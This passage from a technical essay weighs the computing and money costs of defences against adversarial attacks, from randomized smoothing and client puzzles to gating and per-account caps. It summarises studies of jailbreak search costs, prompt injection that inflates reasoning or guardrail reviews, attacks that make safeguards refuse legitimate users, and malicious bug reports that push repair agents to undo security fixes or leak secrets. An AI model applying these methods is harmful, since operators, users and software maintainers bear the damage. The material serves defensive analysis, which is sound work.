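Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide such a proof in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* for a network that chooses σ for each image. They run this network on many noisy copies of the image and take the median of its choices. A theorem similar to the one for votes limits how far a change of a given size can move that median. They certify the image for the noise levels within those limits and keep the smallest radius. If any of these levels gives a wrong label or an abstention, the radius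 is zero. This restores the guarantee, but the defender has to run the certificate for many noise levels instead of one.

In 2024, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, found a more general solution. They point out that some earlier methods which adapted the noise to each input had no valid guarantee. Their own system examines the input in several steps and can use what it learns in one step to decide what to examine in the next. It must see the input only through noise at every step. If step i adds noise with standard deviation σ_i, the radius is

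$$R = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\sum_{i} 1/\sigma_i^{2}}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

This is the ordinary formula with σ replaced by 1/√(Σ 1/σ_i²). Two noisy looks with σ = 0.71 together give the same radius as one look with σ = 0.5. The formula follows from differential privacy, the theory of how much noisy answers reveal about the data behind them. Each noisy look reveals a limited amount about whether somebody altered the input, and these amounts add up according to a known rule, even if each look depends on the results of earlier ones.

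Lyu and colleagues use the first look to find the relevant part of a picture and mask the rest. This leaves fewer useful values for an attacker who may change every pixel value slightly, so the second look needs less noise for the same guarantee. Accuracy rose by up to 15 points on a version of CIFAR-10 designed to reward this kind of adaptation, and certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on ImageNet.

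The defender has to fix the values σ_i beforehand, so the theorem doesn't make it safe to raise the noise when an input looks suspicious. The method doesn't save computation either, since every noisy copy goes through both steps.

### Making the sender do the work

The defender can also make suspected senders do computation, so that the burden doesn't fall on the defender alone. Juels and Brainard (1999), in *Client Puzzles*, proposed this against attackers who flood a server with connection requests. They compare the server to a restaurant with 40 tables that takes bookings up to a day ahead. A saboteur can book every table by phone under false names. If each booking requires solving a puzzle that takes an hour, an ordinary guest can still get a table, but one saboteur can book only 24 of the 40 tables in a day.

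The server makes a puzzle in these steps:

1. Compute a hash X from a secret, the time and the request, and then compute the hash Y of X.
2. Send the client Y and all of X except k bits.
3. The client tries values for the missing bits until the hash of X equals Y. There are 2^k possibilities, so this takes 2^(k−1) attempts on average.
4. The client returns the solution with the time and the request, and the server checks it with a few hashes.

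The server doesn't need to store the puzzle, because it can recompute X from its secret. Each additional missing bit doubles the client's work. Juels and Brainard would issue puzzles only during an attack and make them harder as the attack gets worse, so ordinary users would usually notice nothing. The later *TLS Client Puzzles Extension* (Venhoek, Bokslag and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting web servers require a puzzle before they perform cryptographic operations that take a lot of computation. A filter could also require one before it starts a vote over noisy copies.

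The main objection is that attackers may have plenty of cheap computing power. Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, examined a plan to stop spam by attaching a solved puzzle to every email. In 2004 they estimated that a spammer could run a computer for at most $1 a day. Spammers can also use other people's computers, which they take over with viruses. If spammers controlled a million such machines, holding spam to 1% of email would require a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve for each message. A computer could then send 250 emails a day, only about four times what the average honest one sent. Records from a large British internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would stop many honest people from sending as much email as they did.

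Gardner-Stephen replied in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* that senders should have to solve a puzzle only for mail that a spam filter suspects. This is gating again, and it helps a lot. With the gate's error rates from the running example, a 346-second puzzle would take an honest sender an average of 3.5 seconds per message and a spammer 311 seconds. But an honest sender who triggers a false alarm still waits nearly six minutes. That may be acceptable for email, but it isn't for someone waiting for a chatbot to reply.

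Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, adjust the puzzle to each user's behaviour. They want to stop people from copying a model by sending it many inputs and training their own model on the answers. Such a copy can also serve as the substitute model for a transfer attack. Their server does the following:

1. It runs a set of "teacher" models on the query and measures how much they disagree. The more they disagree, the more an answer would reveal about the training data.
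2. It adds this amount to the user's running total.
3. It compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries.
4. It sets a puzzle whose length grows exponentially with the difference, and releases the model's answer when the user has solved it.

The table shows the total time for all queries on CIFAR-10, and the accuracy of a model trained on the answers.

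| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| Copier with pictures from another dataset | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
| Copier with artificial pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Copier with pictures of the right kind | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

The puzzles slowed one copier by a factor of 174 but hardly affected the ordinary user or the copier in the last row, who made the best copy with the fewest queries. That copier's pictures look like an ordinary user's, so the running total stays normal. The defence therefore works only against copiers who can't get such pictures.

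Even the 174-fold delay is only about 24 hours of computing, or roughly $1 at Laurie and Clayton's price. An attacker could shorten it by using several accounts. With the paper's settings, an account that is 1,000 units above the normal total gets a puzzle about 1,760 times as long as one at the normal total. If the attacker spreads the same excess over ten accounts, each gets a puzzle only about twice as long. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle length for each query separately to prevent this, but they didn't test it.

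The teachers also add to the defender's own computing. The server used 50 teachers for CIFAR-10 and 250 for handwritten digits. If each teacher is as large as the model, 50 of them would add 50 million units a day to the filter's computing, half as much as voting on every input.

A puzzle that visitors' computers must solve can be a very small burden on an attacker. Many websites use a program called Anubis to set such puzzles and keep out AI companies' crawlers. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, calculated how much computing it would take to get past the program. In its default setting, a visitor needs about 65,000 hashes for a week's access to a site. A small free cloud computer can do about 2 million a second, so it could pass the puzzle on 11,508 sites, Ormandy's rough guess at how many used the program, in about six minutes. The sites could set harder puzzles, but these would become a problem for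 people with old phones long before they did for a company with a data centre.

At $1 a day, a puzzle would have to take about three and a half minutes to cost an attacker as much as one query at the commercial price quoted earlier, $2.40 per thousand. A service that can charge money is therefore usually better off doing so. Puzzles make more sense for services that must stay free or anonymous, and against short floods of requests, when the attacker needs a lot of computing power at once.

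## How an attacker can exploit the switch

An attacker can craft an input that fools the undefended model without triggering the gate, so the defense never runs. They can also trigger the gate on purpose with harmless inputs, so that the defender wastes compute on unnecessary votes.

### Keeping the gate quiet

Suppose the gate catches a share g of attacks, the vote stops a share v of the attacks it receives, and a share u of the unflagged attacks would fail against the undefended model anyway. The system then stops a share

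$$g\,v+(1-g)\,u$$

A competent attacker tries to bring u close to zero. The system then stops at most a share g of attacks, however good the vote is.

Suppose attackers adapt to the filter's gate, and its catch rate falls from 90% to 20%. The table shows what happens to the 100 daily attacks if u is zero.

| Gate's catch rate | Attacks that reach the vote | Stopped if the vote is right 80% of the time | Stopped if the vote is perfect |
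|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 72 | 90 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 20 |

Successful attacks triple, from 28 to 84 a day. The defender saves almost no computing, because it runs nearly all the votes on innocent inputs. The extra computing per stopped attack rises from about 14,000 units to 62,000. Restoring the gate would stop 56 more attacks a day, while a perfect vote would stop only four more.

Assuming a fall to 20% is not pessimistic. Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks on query-history detectors first send test queries to learn how the detector decides, then shape later queries to stay under its threshold. The probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested missed every attacked request.

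Gating also makes the attacker's search easier. They only need an input that fools the gate and the undefended model, each of which runs once, whereas they would have to fool the vote if the system voted on every input.

### Setting the gate off on purpose

Suppose an attacker sends the filter 100,000 extra inputs a day that are harmless but look suspicious, such as swimwear photographs sent to a nudity filter. If the gate flags them all, voting on them takes 10 million units of computing. The daily total rises from about 2.0 million units to 12.0 million, and the attacker's inputs account for 83% of it despite being only 9% of all inputs.

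That is still much less than the 110 million units needed to vote on every input, so the flood removes only part of the saving. The timing may matter more than the total. At 0.15 seconds per vote, the 2019 figure, one graphics card needs about 4.2 hours for the extra votes, which is manageable if they are spread over a day. If the whole flood arrives within an hour, the card falls more than three hours behind, and innocent users whose inputs the gate has flagged also have to wait.

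The flood also reaches the human reviewers. If the vote abstains on 12% of it, they get 12,000 inputs a day on top of the usual 1,200 or so, which lowers the share of real attacks among flagged inputs from 0.9% to 0.08%. A defender who raises the gate's threshold to reduce the load will let more attacks through unflagged.

The attacker risks little, because sending these inputs breaks no rules. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the flood would cost $240 a day, or nothing on a free service.

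An attacker can also cause false alarms for other users. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a language model's safeguard refuse a legitimate user's requests, for example by hiding a trigger in the user's software settings. The user can find and remove the trigger by inspecting those settings, but first has to suspect that it is there.

### Attacks that raise a model's running cost

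Most of the evidence on slowdown attacks comes from models that use more computing on some inputs than on others. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for short texts that make language models use as much energy and time as possible. Unfamiliar strings take more tokens. For example, "Athazagoraphobia" takes four, but one typo raises that to seven. Longer outputs also add work.

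The best sponge examples raised energy use and delay by a factor of about 30. Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translator, using only its response times to guide the search. A text of 50 characters took up to 6 seconds instead of 1 millisecond. The effect on image models was weaker.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked image classifiers that work much like a gated defence. These networks have several exits, and an image leaves at the first one where the network is confident enough. Their attack, DeepSloth, uses projected gradient descent to minimise the network's confidence at every exit, and removed 90% to 100% of the computational saving from early exits. Ordinary attacks often made images leave earlier, because they produced confident mistakes.

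In one test, a small device handled easy images itself and sent the others to a larger model in the cloud. DeepSloth raised the share sent to the cloud from 5% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 99.97% on a harder benchmark, making the victim's delay 1.5 to 5 times as long. Each attacked image took about 2 milliseconds to make, but the attacker did more computation than the victim because each image takes several gradient computations. A single change that the attacker could reuse on any image avoided this work, but it reduced the victim's saving by only 3% to 21%.

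Routers are another kind of gate, sending easy questions to a cheap language model and difficult ones to an expensive model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) shows that attackers can alter a question to make the router choose the expensive model. In *RerouteGuard* (2026), such attacks succeeded close to 90% of the time on two of four routers when the attacker had partial knowledge of the routers.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are especially exposed. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid unrelated puzzles in documents that a model reads while answering a user's question. On three sets of questions, this multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by up to 13, 46 and 12, usually with little change in accuracy. The operator pays for the extra tokens even though the user sees a normal answer.

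Newer models were no more resistant. Without an attack, OpenAI's o3-mini and the later GPT-5 both wrote about 560 reasoning tokens per question. Under attack, o3-mini wrote about 2,200 and GPT-5 about 3,600. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 under attack, which costs roughly 20 cents per question at its price of $50 per million tokens.

An attacker can also target the compute-heavy check itself. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on guardrails, here language models that review each action an AI agent proposes. Text planted in web pages or files made the reviews 13 to 63 times as long. In the worst case, one review took more than 12 minutes, 148 times the normal delay. More capable guardrails sometimes took even longer because they followed the planted text more faithfully. A vote over 100 copies is safer in this respect because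 no input can make it take more than 100 runs.

Studies differ on how much slowdown attacks hurt other users. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, simulated a server on which 10% of requests were hostile and answers could run to 32,000 tokens. The hostile requests took 64% of the computing time and halved the number of ordinary requests served. But Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that when 50% to 75% of requests were hostile, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for an answer to begin.

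The difference probably comes from the servers. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled requests one at a time, so a long request delayed everyone behind it. Wang and colleagues used continuous batching, which runs many requests together and admits a new one whenever another finishes. Batching shortens the wait until the server's memory is full, but the operator still pays for the long answers. When Wang and colleagues attacked the memory, the wait for an answer to begin grew by a factor of up to 742.

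*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that searching for slowdown inputs can also take prohibitively long, partly because each success slows down the attacker's own tests. Liu and colleagues avoided this with a small network that predicts in 0.2 milliseconds how long a model will reason about a prompt. Their prompts read like ordinary difficult questions. Combined input and output checks flagged only 1.6% of them, but flagged every prompt from two older attacks.

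### What the attacker learns when the defence switches on

An attacker who times the answers can often tell whether the gate flagged an input. Suppose a vote adds 140 milliseconds and network delays have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. If the attacker times a single answer and sets the cut-off halfway between the average times with and without a vote, they guess wrong about 8% of the time. Averaging the times of four answers to the same input reduces the error rate to about 0.3%.

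An attacker can also detect the vote from the answers. If each query gets fresh noise, a borderline input may get different answers on different tries, whereas a classifier without noise always gives the same one. If the service reports vote shares, a vote over 100 copies produces only whole percentages.

An attacker can use either clue to learn whether the gate fired, which is all a label-only attack needs. They can therefore search for the gate's boundary as they would search for a classifier's. They can do much of this search with harmless inputs, which don't get accounts suspended.

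The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that builds adversarial inputs from processing times alone. Wang and colleagues used the pauses between tokens to estimate how full the server's memory was and time their attack. Such leaks can also harm innocent users. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), someone watching the network traffic could work out the topic of a user's conversation with a language model.

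### Random checks on unflagged inputs

The defender can send a random share a of unflagged inputs to the vote. If u is zero, the system then stops a share

$$v\,\big(g+(1-g)\,a\big)$$

of attacks. With g = 20%, v = 80% and a = 1%, this is 16.6% instead of 16%. The checks use about 980,000 units a day, which nearly doubles the extra computing and works out at 1.5 million units for each additional attack stopped.

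Random checks are more useful for discovering that the gate has failed. A month of them would include about 24 missed attacks if the gate catches 20% of attacks, but only about three if it catches 90%. The defender still has to recognise those attacks. If the vote disagrees with the single run on 5% of innocent inputs, human reviewers would have to look through about 500 disagreements a day, fewer than one of which would be an attack.

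*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) models random checks on a service provider as repeated independent draws. When the checks are frequent and never miss, a provider must cheat very rarely to avoid detection for even a minute. The filter's checks are much weaker. Each unflagged attack has a 0.8% chance of being stopped by a vote, so on average 124 get through before the first one fails.

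*Audit Games* (2013) adds a punishment for attackers whom the defender catches. For the filter, the punishment would have to be at least 124 times the gain from one successful attack to make attacking unprofitable. Losing an account that takes a minute to replace is unlikely to be enough.

### A spending cap per account

The defender can also limit how many votes each account can trigger. An ordinary account among the filter's 50,000 triggers a vote about once every five days, so a cap of five votes a day would hardly ever affect it, but an attacker would need 20,000 accounts to trigger 100,000 votes in a day. Among innocent users, the cap mainly hurts those whose inputs look suspicious. About 98 of the 500 swimwear shops in the earlier example would exceed it on any given day.

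The system also needs a rule for flagged inputs beyond the cap. If it gives them to the undefended model, an attacker can use up the cap with five harmless inputs and then attack freely. If it refuses them, it also turns away the shops' pictures.

Zhou and colleagues saw both problems when they cut off guardrail reviews after 30 seconds. When the system allowed actions whose review had timed out, an agent submitted a payment without any review. When the system blocked such actions, it stopped 34 of 55, and the agent completed three of ten shopping tasks instead of five. For a content filter, a slow queue may be the best compromise, because the shops' pictures still get through eventually and the attacker can't avoid the vote by using up the cap.

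The defender can also cap the work done on each request. Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing systems for the worst case and limiting the energy or time an input may use. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, lowering the answer limit from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 cut the hostile requests' share of computing from 64% to 27%. But a limit that low would cut off some long, legitimate answers.

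Account caps don't work well against puzzles hidden in documents, because the requests that use the most compute come from innocent users. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning based on the user's question alone, which the attacker can't change, but a short question about a difficult document may then get too little reasoning.

### Making every answer take the same time

The defender can hide the gate's decisions by holding back every answer until a vote would have finished, which takes almost no computing. *Mirage* (2026) uses the same idea to hide when a language-model server has reused stored work. The server still reuses the work, but delays the answer until it would have been ready without the reuse.

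With the filter, everybody would wait an extra 140 milliseconds because of the 1% of inputs that the gate flags. Most people uploading a picture wouldn't notice. But if the slow check is a guardrail that can take minutes, making every user wait that long would be unacceptable.

The server has to enforce the delay itself. In *Time Will Tell* (2024), models' response times revealed how they had classified something. The paper tested a weaker remedy, asking the models to write 60-word explanations, but the timing attack still succeeded 61.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 80.3% on a smaller Google model, Gemma 2.

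Equal delays don't hide changes in the answers themselves. Fixed noise and label-only answers would hide those changes, but fixed noise also helps attackers who compare similar inputs.

### Switching off slowly

If the defence switches off after each input, the attacker can find out exactly which inputs set it off. The defender can make these inputs harder to identify by leaving the defence on for a while. If one flag led to votes on all of an account's inputs for the next 24 hours, about 19% of the filter's inputs would get a vote, using 19 million units a day.

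Waiting for three flags in a day takes far less computation. If false alarms fall on users at random, only about 50 innocent accounts a day reach three, and voting on all their inputs for the next day adds about 100,000 units. If an account makes 20 attacks a day, even a gate that catches only 20% of attacks would flag it at least three times on 79% of days. But the attacker can escape by opening a new account.

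A switch that turns off slowly is risky if it controls the whole service. A short flood of suspicious inputs could turn on voting for everyone, at 100 million units a day until the defence switches off. With a separate switch for each account, the attacker can trigger extra votes only on inputs from accounts they control.

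## Weighing the defender's cost against the attacker's

A defence is worth using on an input if it prevents a greater expected loss than it costs. Let p be the probability that the input is an attack, L the defender's loss if the attack succeeds, r the reduction in its chance of success, and c the full extra cost of the defence. The defender should apply it when

$$p\,L\,r>c$$

This rule doesn't include the attacker's spending. Making attacks more expensive helps the defender only if, as a result, more attacks fail or are never attempted.

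### Break-even losses for the filter

Dividing c by p × r gives the break-even loss, above which the defence is worthwhile. Suppose the 100-unit vote halves an attack's chance of success, so r = 0.5. About 0.9% of the inputs that the filter's gate flags are attacks, so voting on them is worthwhile if a successful attack causes a loss of more than about 22,000 units. Only one in 10,000 of all inputs is an attack, so if the filter votes on every input, the break-even loss is 2 million units.

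A defender who already votes on flagged inputs needs a separate break-even loss to decide whether to vote on the rest. That loss is about 20 million units, because the gate misses ten attacks among about 990,000 unflagged inputs. The last column of the table assumes that a unit of computing costs a thousandth of a cent.

| Inputs that get the vote | Chance of an attack | Break-even loss in units | In dollars |
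|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged inputs | 0.89% | 22,000 | $0.22 |
| All inputs | 0.01% | 2 million | $20 |
| Unflagged inputs, added to the flagged ones | 0.001% | 20 million | $200 |

If each successful attack does $50 of damage, voting only on flagged inputs prevents $2,250 of damage a day and costs $10. Voting on every input prevents $2,500 and costs $1,000. That still saves more than it costs, but the defender spends an extra $990 a day to prevent another $250 of damage.

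If attackers learn to avoid the gate and it catches only 20% of attacks, the unflagged inputs contain 80 attacks a day. The break-even loss for voting on those inputs then falls to about $25, which makes voting on everything the better choice.

### The full cost of a defence

Computing is often the smallest part of c. Suppose the vote abstains on 12% of inputs, as the 2019 smoothed classifier did with 100 copies, and each abstention costs 50 cents in human review. Review then adds six cents per input, while computing costs a tenth of a cent. This raises the break-even loss from 22 cents to about $14 for flagged inputs, and from $20 to $1,220 for all inputs.

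A defence can look inexpensive because it refuses so much. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the price per query of defences for models that read both text and images. SAGE had the lowest price, partly because it led to shorter answers. But when the researchers combined it with decoy images on Google's Gemini models, it refused between 76% and 100% of harmless requests.

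*CapLite* (2026) compares defences that protect AI agents from prompt injection. Two of them, CaMeL and CapLite, stopped nearly all attacks and were about equally useful, but CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task and CapLite used 17,100, which was fewer than the 28,000 used by the undefended agent. Another defence, DRIFT, let no attacks through on four small models, but agents running on those models completed only 5% to 10% of their tasks.

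Defences also vary in how many copies they run. *SecurityLingua* (2025) reports that Erase-and-check, a method similar to SmoothLLM, uses 20 altered copies of each prompt by default. That is far fewer than 100, but running a language model once takes much more computing than running a small image classifier once.

The reduction r depends on which other defences are in place. For the six weaker safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, r was 0.17 without a guard model but only 0.01 with one. If a defender already has the guard model, the loss must therefore be 17 times as large for those safeguards to be worthwhile.

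### When an attacker gives up

An attacker who cares about profit will continue as long as

$$s\,V>a$$

where s is the chance of success, V the value of success to the attacker, and a the cost of going on. Money already spent doesn't count. Someone who has spent $90 on a search should still spend another $10 if that gives them a good chance of a $50 prize.

V can differ greatly from the defender's loss L. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, give the example of a patent that cost its owner a million dollars but may be worth far more to a competitor who already has factories and customers. They also multiply V by the attacker's confidence that the prize is genuine, and a defender can lower that confidence with decoys.

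*TRACE* (2026) compares attacks with different success rates by dividing the average effort per attempt by the success rate to get the expected effort per success. The table applies this method to the results of Byun and colleagues, who added noise to a classifier's input to hinder an attack that uses only the predicted labels. It counts the full query limit for every attempt, at $2.40 per thousand queries.

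| Defence and attack | Queries per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 10,000 | 89.2% | $27 |
| Noise, no repeated queries | 10,000 | 22.7% | $106 |
| Noise, each query sent 20 times | 200,000 | 46.6% | $1,030 |

An attacker who can switch to another picture after a failure would choose the shorter attack, so the noise makes each success take about four times as much work. An attacker who needs one particular picture to get through may have to use the longer attack, which takes 38 times as much work as the attack without noise and still fails more than half the time.

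A fivefold increase in cost deters only attackers whose expected gain was less than five times their original cost. Suppose the price of a successful attack on the filter rises from $28 to $140. Of the 100 daily attacks, 70 are worth $50 each to the attackers, 25 are worth $120 each and five are worth $2,000 each. Only the last five are still profitable, so the number of attacks falls by 95%. But those five account for $10,000 of the original $16,500 in daily gains. If the defender's losses are proportional to the attackers' gains, they fall by only 39%.

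Deterrence works only on people who expect the higher cost and care about it, unlike blocking an attack, which works however much the attacker is willing to spend. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues accept that a defender can't outspend an attacker with a mission, who may be willing to spend almost anything to succeed. They expect modest costs to work better against automated mass attacks, which make little money from each target.

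### The cheapest way in

Making an attack take more resources matters only if people would actually use that attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computing it takes to jailbreak language models, using 200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The table shows, for two sizes of Qwen2.5, the average computing per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, at which an attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

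| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, which uses gradients | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

The larger model is 20 times as hard to attack with GCG, but an attacker can use the templates instead. Running the template attack on all 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on one graphics card, or at most 18 seconds per request on average.

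Extra safety training of another model raised the cost of the template attack by only 16%, which would deter only attackers who were barely breaking even. The training also seems to have helped GCG, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The computing needed varied up to fivefold between kinds of harm on the same model, a difference hidden by averages over many requests.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, found a similar pattern in detectors of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Their data describe 11,055 websites by 30 features, each rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They set a cost for every improvement a phisher could make to a rating:

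- One or two units for changes that take hours or days, such as getting a free security certificate.
- Three or six units for changes that take days or weeks, such as getting listed by Google.
- Four or eight units for changes that take weeks or months, such as building up real traffic.

They then took 300 phishing sites that four different classifiers all detected, and computed the lowest-cost set of changes that would get each site past each classifier. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median cost of evasion was two units for all of them. For each classifier, three features accounted for at least 78% of the changes.

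A better classifier can't help much if a low-cost change is enough to fool it. In tests on one of the classifiers, doubling the cost of the quick changes doubled the median cost of an attack, from two units to four. Doubling the cost of the slowest changes did not change the median, because attackers had little reason to use them.

Removing easy ways to evade detection only partly worked. Allagan and colleagues tried eight features, most of them slow to change, and assumed that phishers had no time to make the slowest ones look fully legitimate. Between 17% and 19% of the sites then could not evade three of the classifiers. For the other sites, the median cost was still two units, because the detectors still relied on the security certificate.

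Using fewer features also lowered the accuracy of those three classifiers by five to six points. If the same trade applied to the filter that receives one attack in 10,000 inputs, each successful attack would have to do as much harm as about 3,000 ordinary mistakes to justify the trade. The data are old and the costs are measured in time instead of money, so these figures are only a guide to real phishing.

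### Why the ratio of the two bills can mislead

Suppose a defender spends $1 per attack and raises the attacker's cost from $10 to $20. If the attack is worth $100 to the attacker, the attacker goes ahead anyway, and the defender has wasted a dollar. Another defender spends $10 to raise the attacker's cost from $10 to $11. If the attack was worth only $10.50, the attacker gives up. If the attack would have done $1,000 of damage, the defender has saved $990.

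The ratio also depends on whether we count the defender's spending per input or per attack. For example, a defence might cost one cent per input and add $10 to the cost of an attack. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the defender spends $100 per attack to add that $10.

The ratio does matter if attackers have a limited budget. An attacker with $1,000 can make 100 attacks at $10 each but only 50 at $20 each, even if each one would be profitable.

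Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose a ratio of this kind for honeypots, fake computer systems that attract intruders and waste their time. Their Deception Exchange Rate is the attackers' wasted effort, weighted by how much each attacker matters, divided by the defender's resources. They also require the defence to cost less than the loss it prevents, because a good ratio alone isn't enough.

The honeypot's developers have so far measured only the burden on the defender. The honeypot answers common commands with ordinary software and passes unusual ones to a language model. The developers cut the defender's average use from about 13,100 tokens per session to 4,900 by improving this division of work, shortening prompts and storing answers.

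In a worked example, a visitor types 18 commands, compared with about 40 in the busiest session, and stays a third as long as the longest visitor. The example scores the attacker's effort at 0.29 and the defender's cost at 0.6, and dividing the first by the second gives a rate of about 0.5. Each score is relative to the highest values in the honeypot's own records, so the rate doesn't mean that the defender spent twice as much as the attacker. It could help a defender choose between two honeypots, but not decide whether either is worth running.

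### Paying once for many attacks

The defender pays for every input that gets the vote, whereas an attacker may pay for a search once and reuse the result. If the search costs F, each use costs m, and the attack works n times before the defender blocks it, the attacker's cost per use is

$$\frac{F}{n}+m$$

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated F for leading language models in July 2026. They combined 67 known tricks at random into 1,000 jailbreaks and looked for universal ones, meaning those that got answers to at least 75% of the forbidden requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. Their estimates assume an attacker who limits queries by trying each jailbreak on eight requests first, then testing it on about 100 only if it works on at least half of the eight.

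The table shows F spread over different numbers of uses, without m.

| Model and field | 1 use | 100 uses | 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, chemical weapons | $102 | $1.02 | $0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hacking | $581 | $5.81 | $0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every field tested | over $14,200 | over $142 | over $1.42 |

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the two models in the last row. They are 95% confident that finding one this way would cost at least $14,200, if one exists among combinations of this kind.

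A cleverer search can be much less expensive. The $102 search would cost $719 without the quick first test. When an expert chose 500 combinations by hand, the number of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 rose from 63 to 385. The estimates also assume that the attacker has the researchers' tools, and the tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. But the prices don't include the cost of suspended accounts.

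Reusing a jailbreak can cancel out even a large difference in safeguards. A $14,200 jailbreak that 10,000 people share costs each of them about as much as a $102 jailbreak that 72 people share. The defender can respond by blocking each jailbreak sooner. If the $14,200 jailbreak stops working after 100 uses instead of 10,000, its cost per use rises from $1.42 to $142. The defender pays to block each jailbreak once rather than paying on every input.

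*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, pays people who report them, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what an amateur criminal might pay. In a simulation with made-up figures, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because the dangerous projects took a long time to carry out. The company could therefore take a month to respond, but that would be far too slow for an attack that takes an hour.

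Timm and colleagues also point out that attackers can switch between models. If criminals move from a well-protected model to one that costs $102 to jailbreak, the company that protected its model has reduced its own losses, but the public may be no safer.

### A comparison in dollars

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, measured what both sides spend when attackers target systems that automatically write repairs for bugs reported by the public. They had a small language model write 51 malicious reports about five well-known Python projects. Some were written to make the system undo an earlier security fix or add code that leaks secrets, and others only to waste its time. The system wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

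They also tried language models as filters, and tested them on 100 genuine reports to count false alarms.

| Step | Price per report | Malicious reports caught | False alarms on 100 genuine reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a malicious report | $0.0003 | – | – |
| Filtering with GPT-4.1-mini | $0.0010 | 24% | 34 |
| Filtering with o4-mini | $0.0027 | 47% | 3 |
| Running the repair system | $0.87 | – | – |

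Przymus and colleagues conclude that the imbalance favours attackers, since the better filter costs nine times as much as writing a malicious report and misses more than half of such reports. But the filter's cost should be compared with the cost of the repair runs it prevents, not with the cost of writing a report. The filter costs a quarter of a cent per report, and each malicious report it catches saves an 87-cent repair run. The filter therefore saves more than it costs if more than about one report in 150 is malicious, even ignoring the damage a bad patch can do.

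False alarms matter much more than the price of the filter. If each false alarm takes $5 of a developer's time, the o4-mini filter costs about 15 cents per genuine report and the GPT-4.1-mini filter about $1.70. At that rate, the GPT-4.1-mini filter is 11 times as expensive overall, despite its lower price per call. It also catches half as many attacks.

Whether 15 cents is too much depends on the damage an attack would do. Suppose a successful attack on widely used software does $10,000 of harm. If the o4-mini filter catches successful and unsuccessful attacks equally well, it lowers an attack's chance of success from 90% to about 48%. The filter is then worth using if more than about one report in 27,000 is malicious.

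These calculations probably overstate how well the filter works, because the attackers didn't design their reports to get past it and the genuine reports came from a single project. They also understate the attacker's cost, since they count only generating the text, not designing the attack or obtaining accounts. Even so, an attacker can easily run up the defender's bill with reports that each cost a thirtieth of a cent and trigger an 87-cent repair run.

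### When some errors are worse than others

Attacks differ in how much harm they do, so the defender should calculate p × L × r for each kind of attack and add up the results. Suppose 99 of the filter's 100 daily attacks do $1 of damage each and the other does $1,000. A vote that halves the success rate of the small attacks but has no effect on the large one saves $49.50 a day. Using the average loss and average reduction across all 100 attacks instead would give $544.

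Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, apply this idea to certificates. The defender first lists the cost of mistaking each class for each other class. The certificate then covers only the costly mistakes:

$$R_{\text{cost}}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{costly}})\right)$$

Here p_A is the leading class's share of the vote, as before, and p_costly is the largest share of any class that would be a costly mistake.

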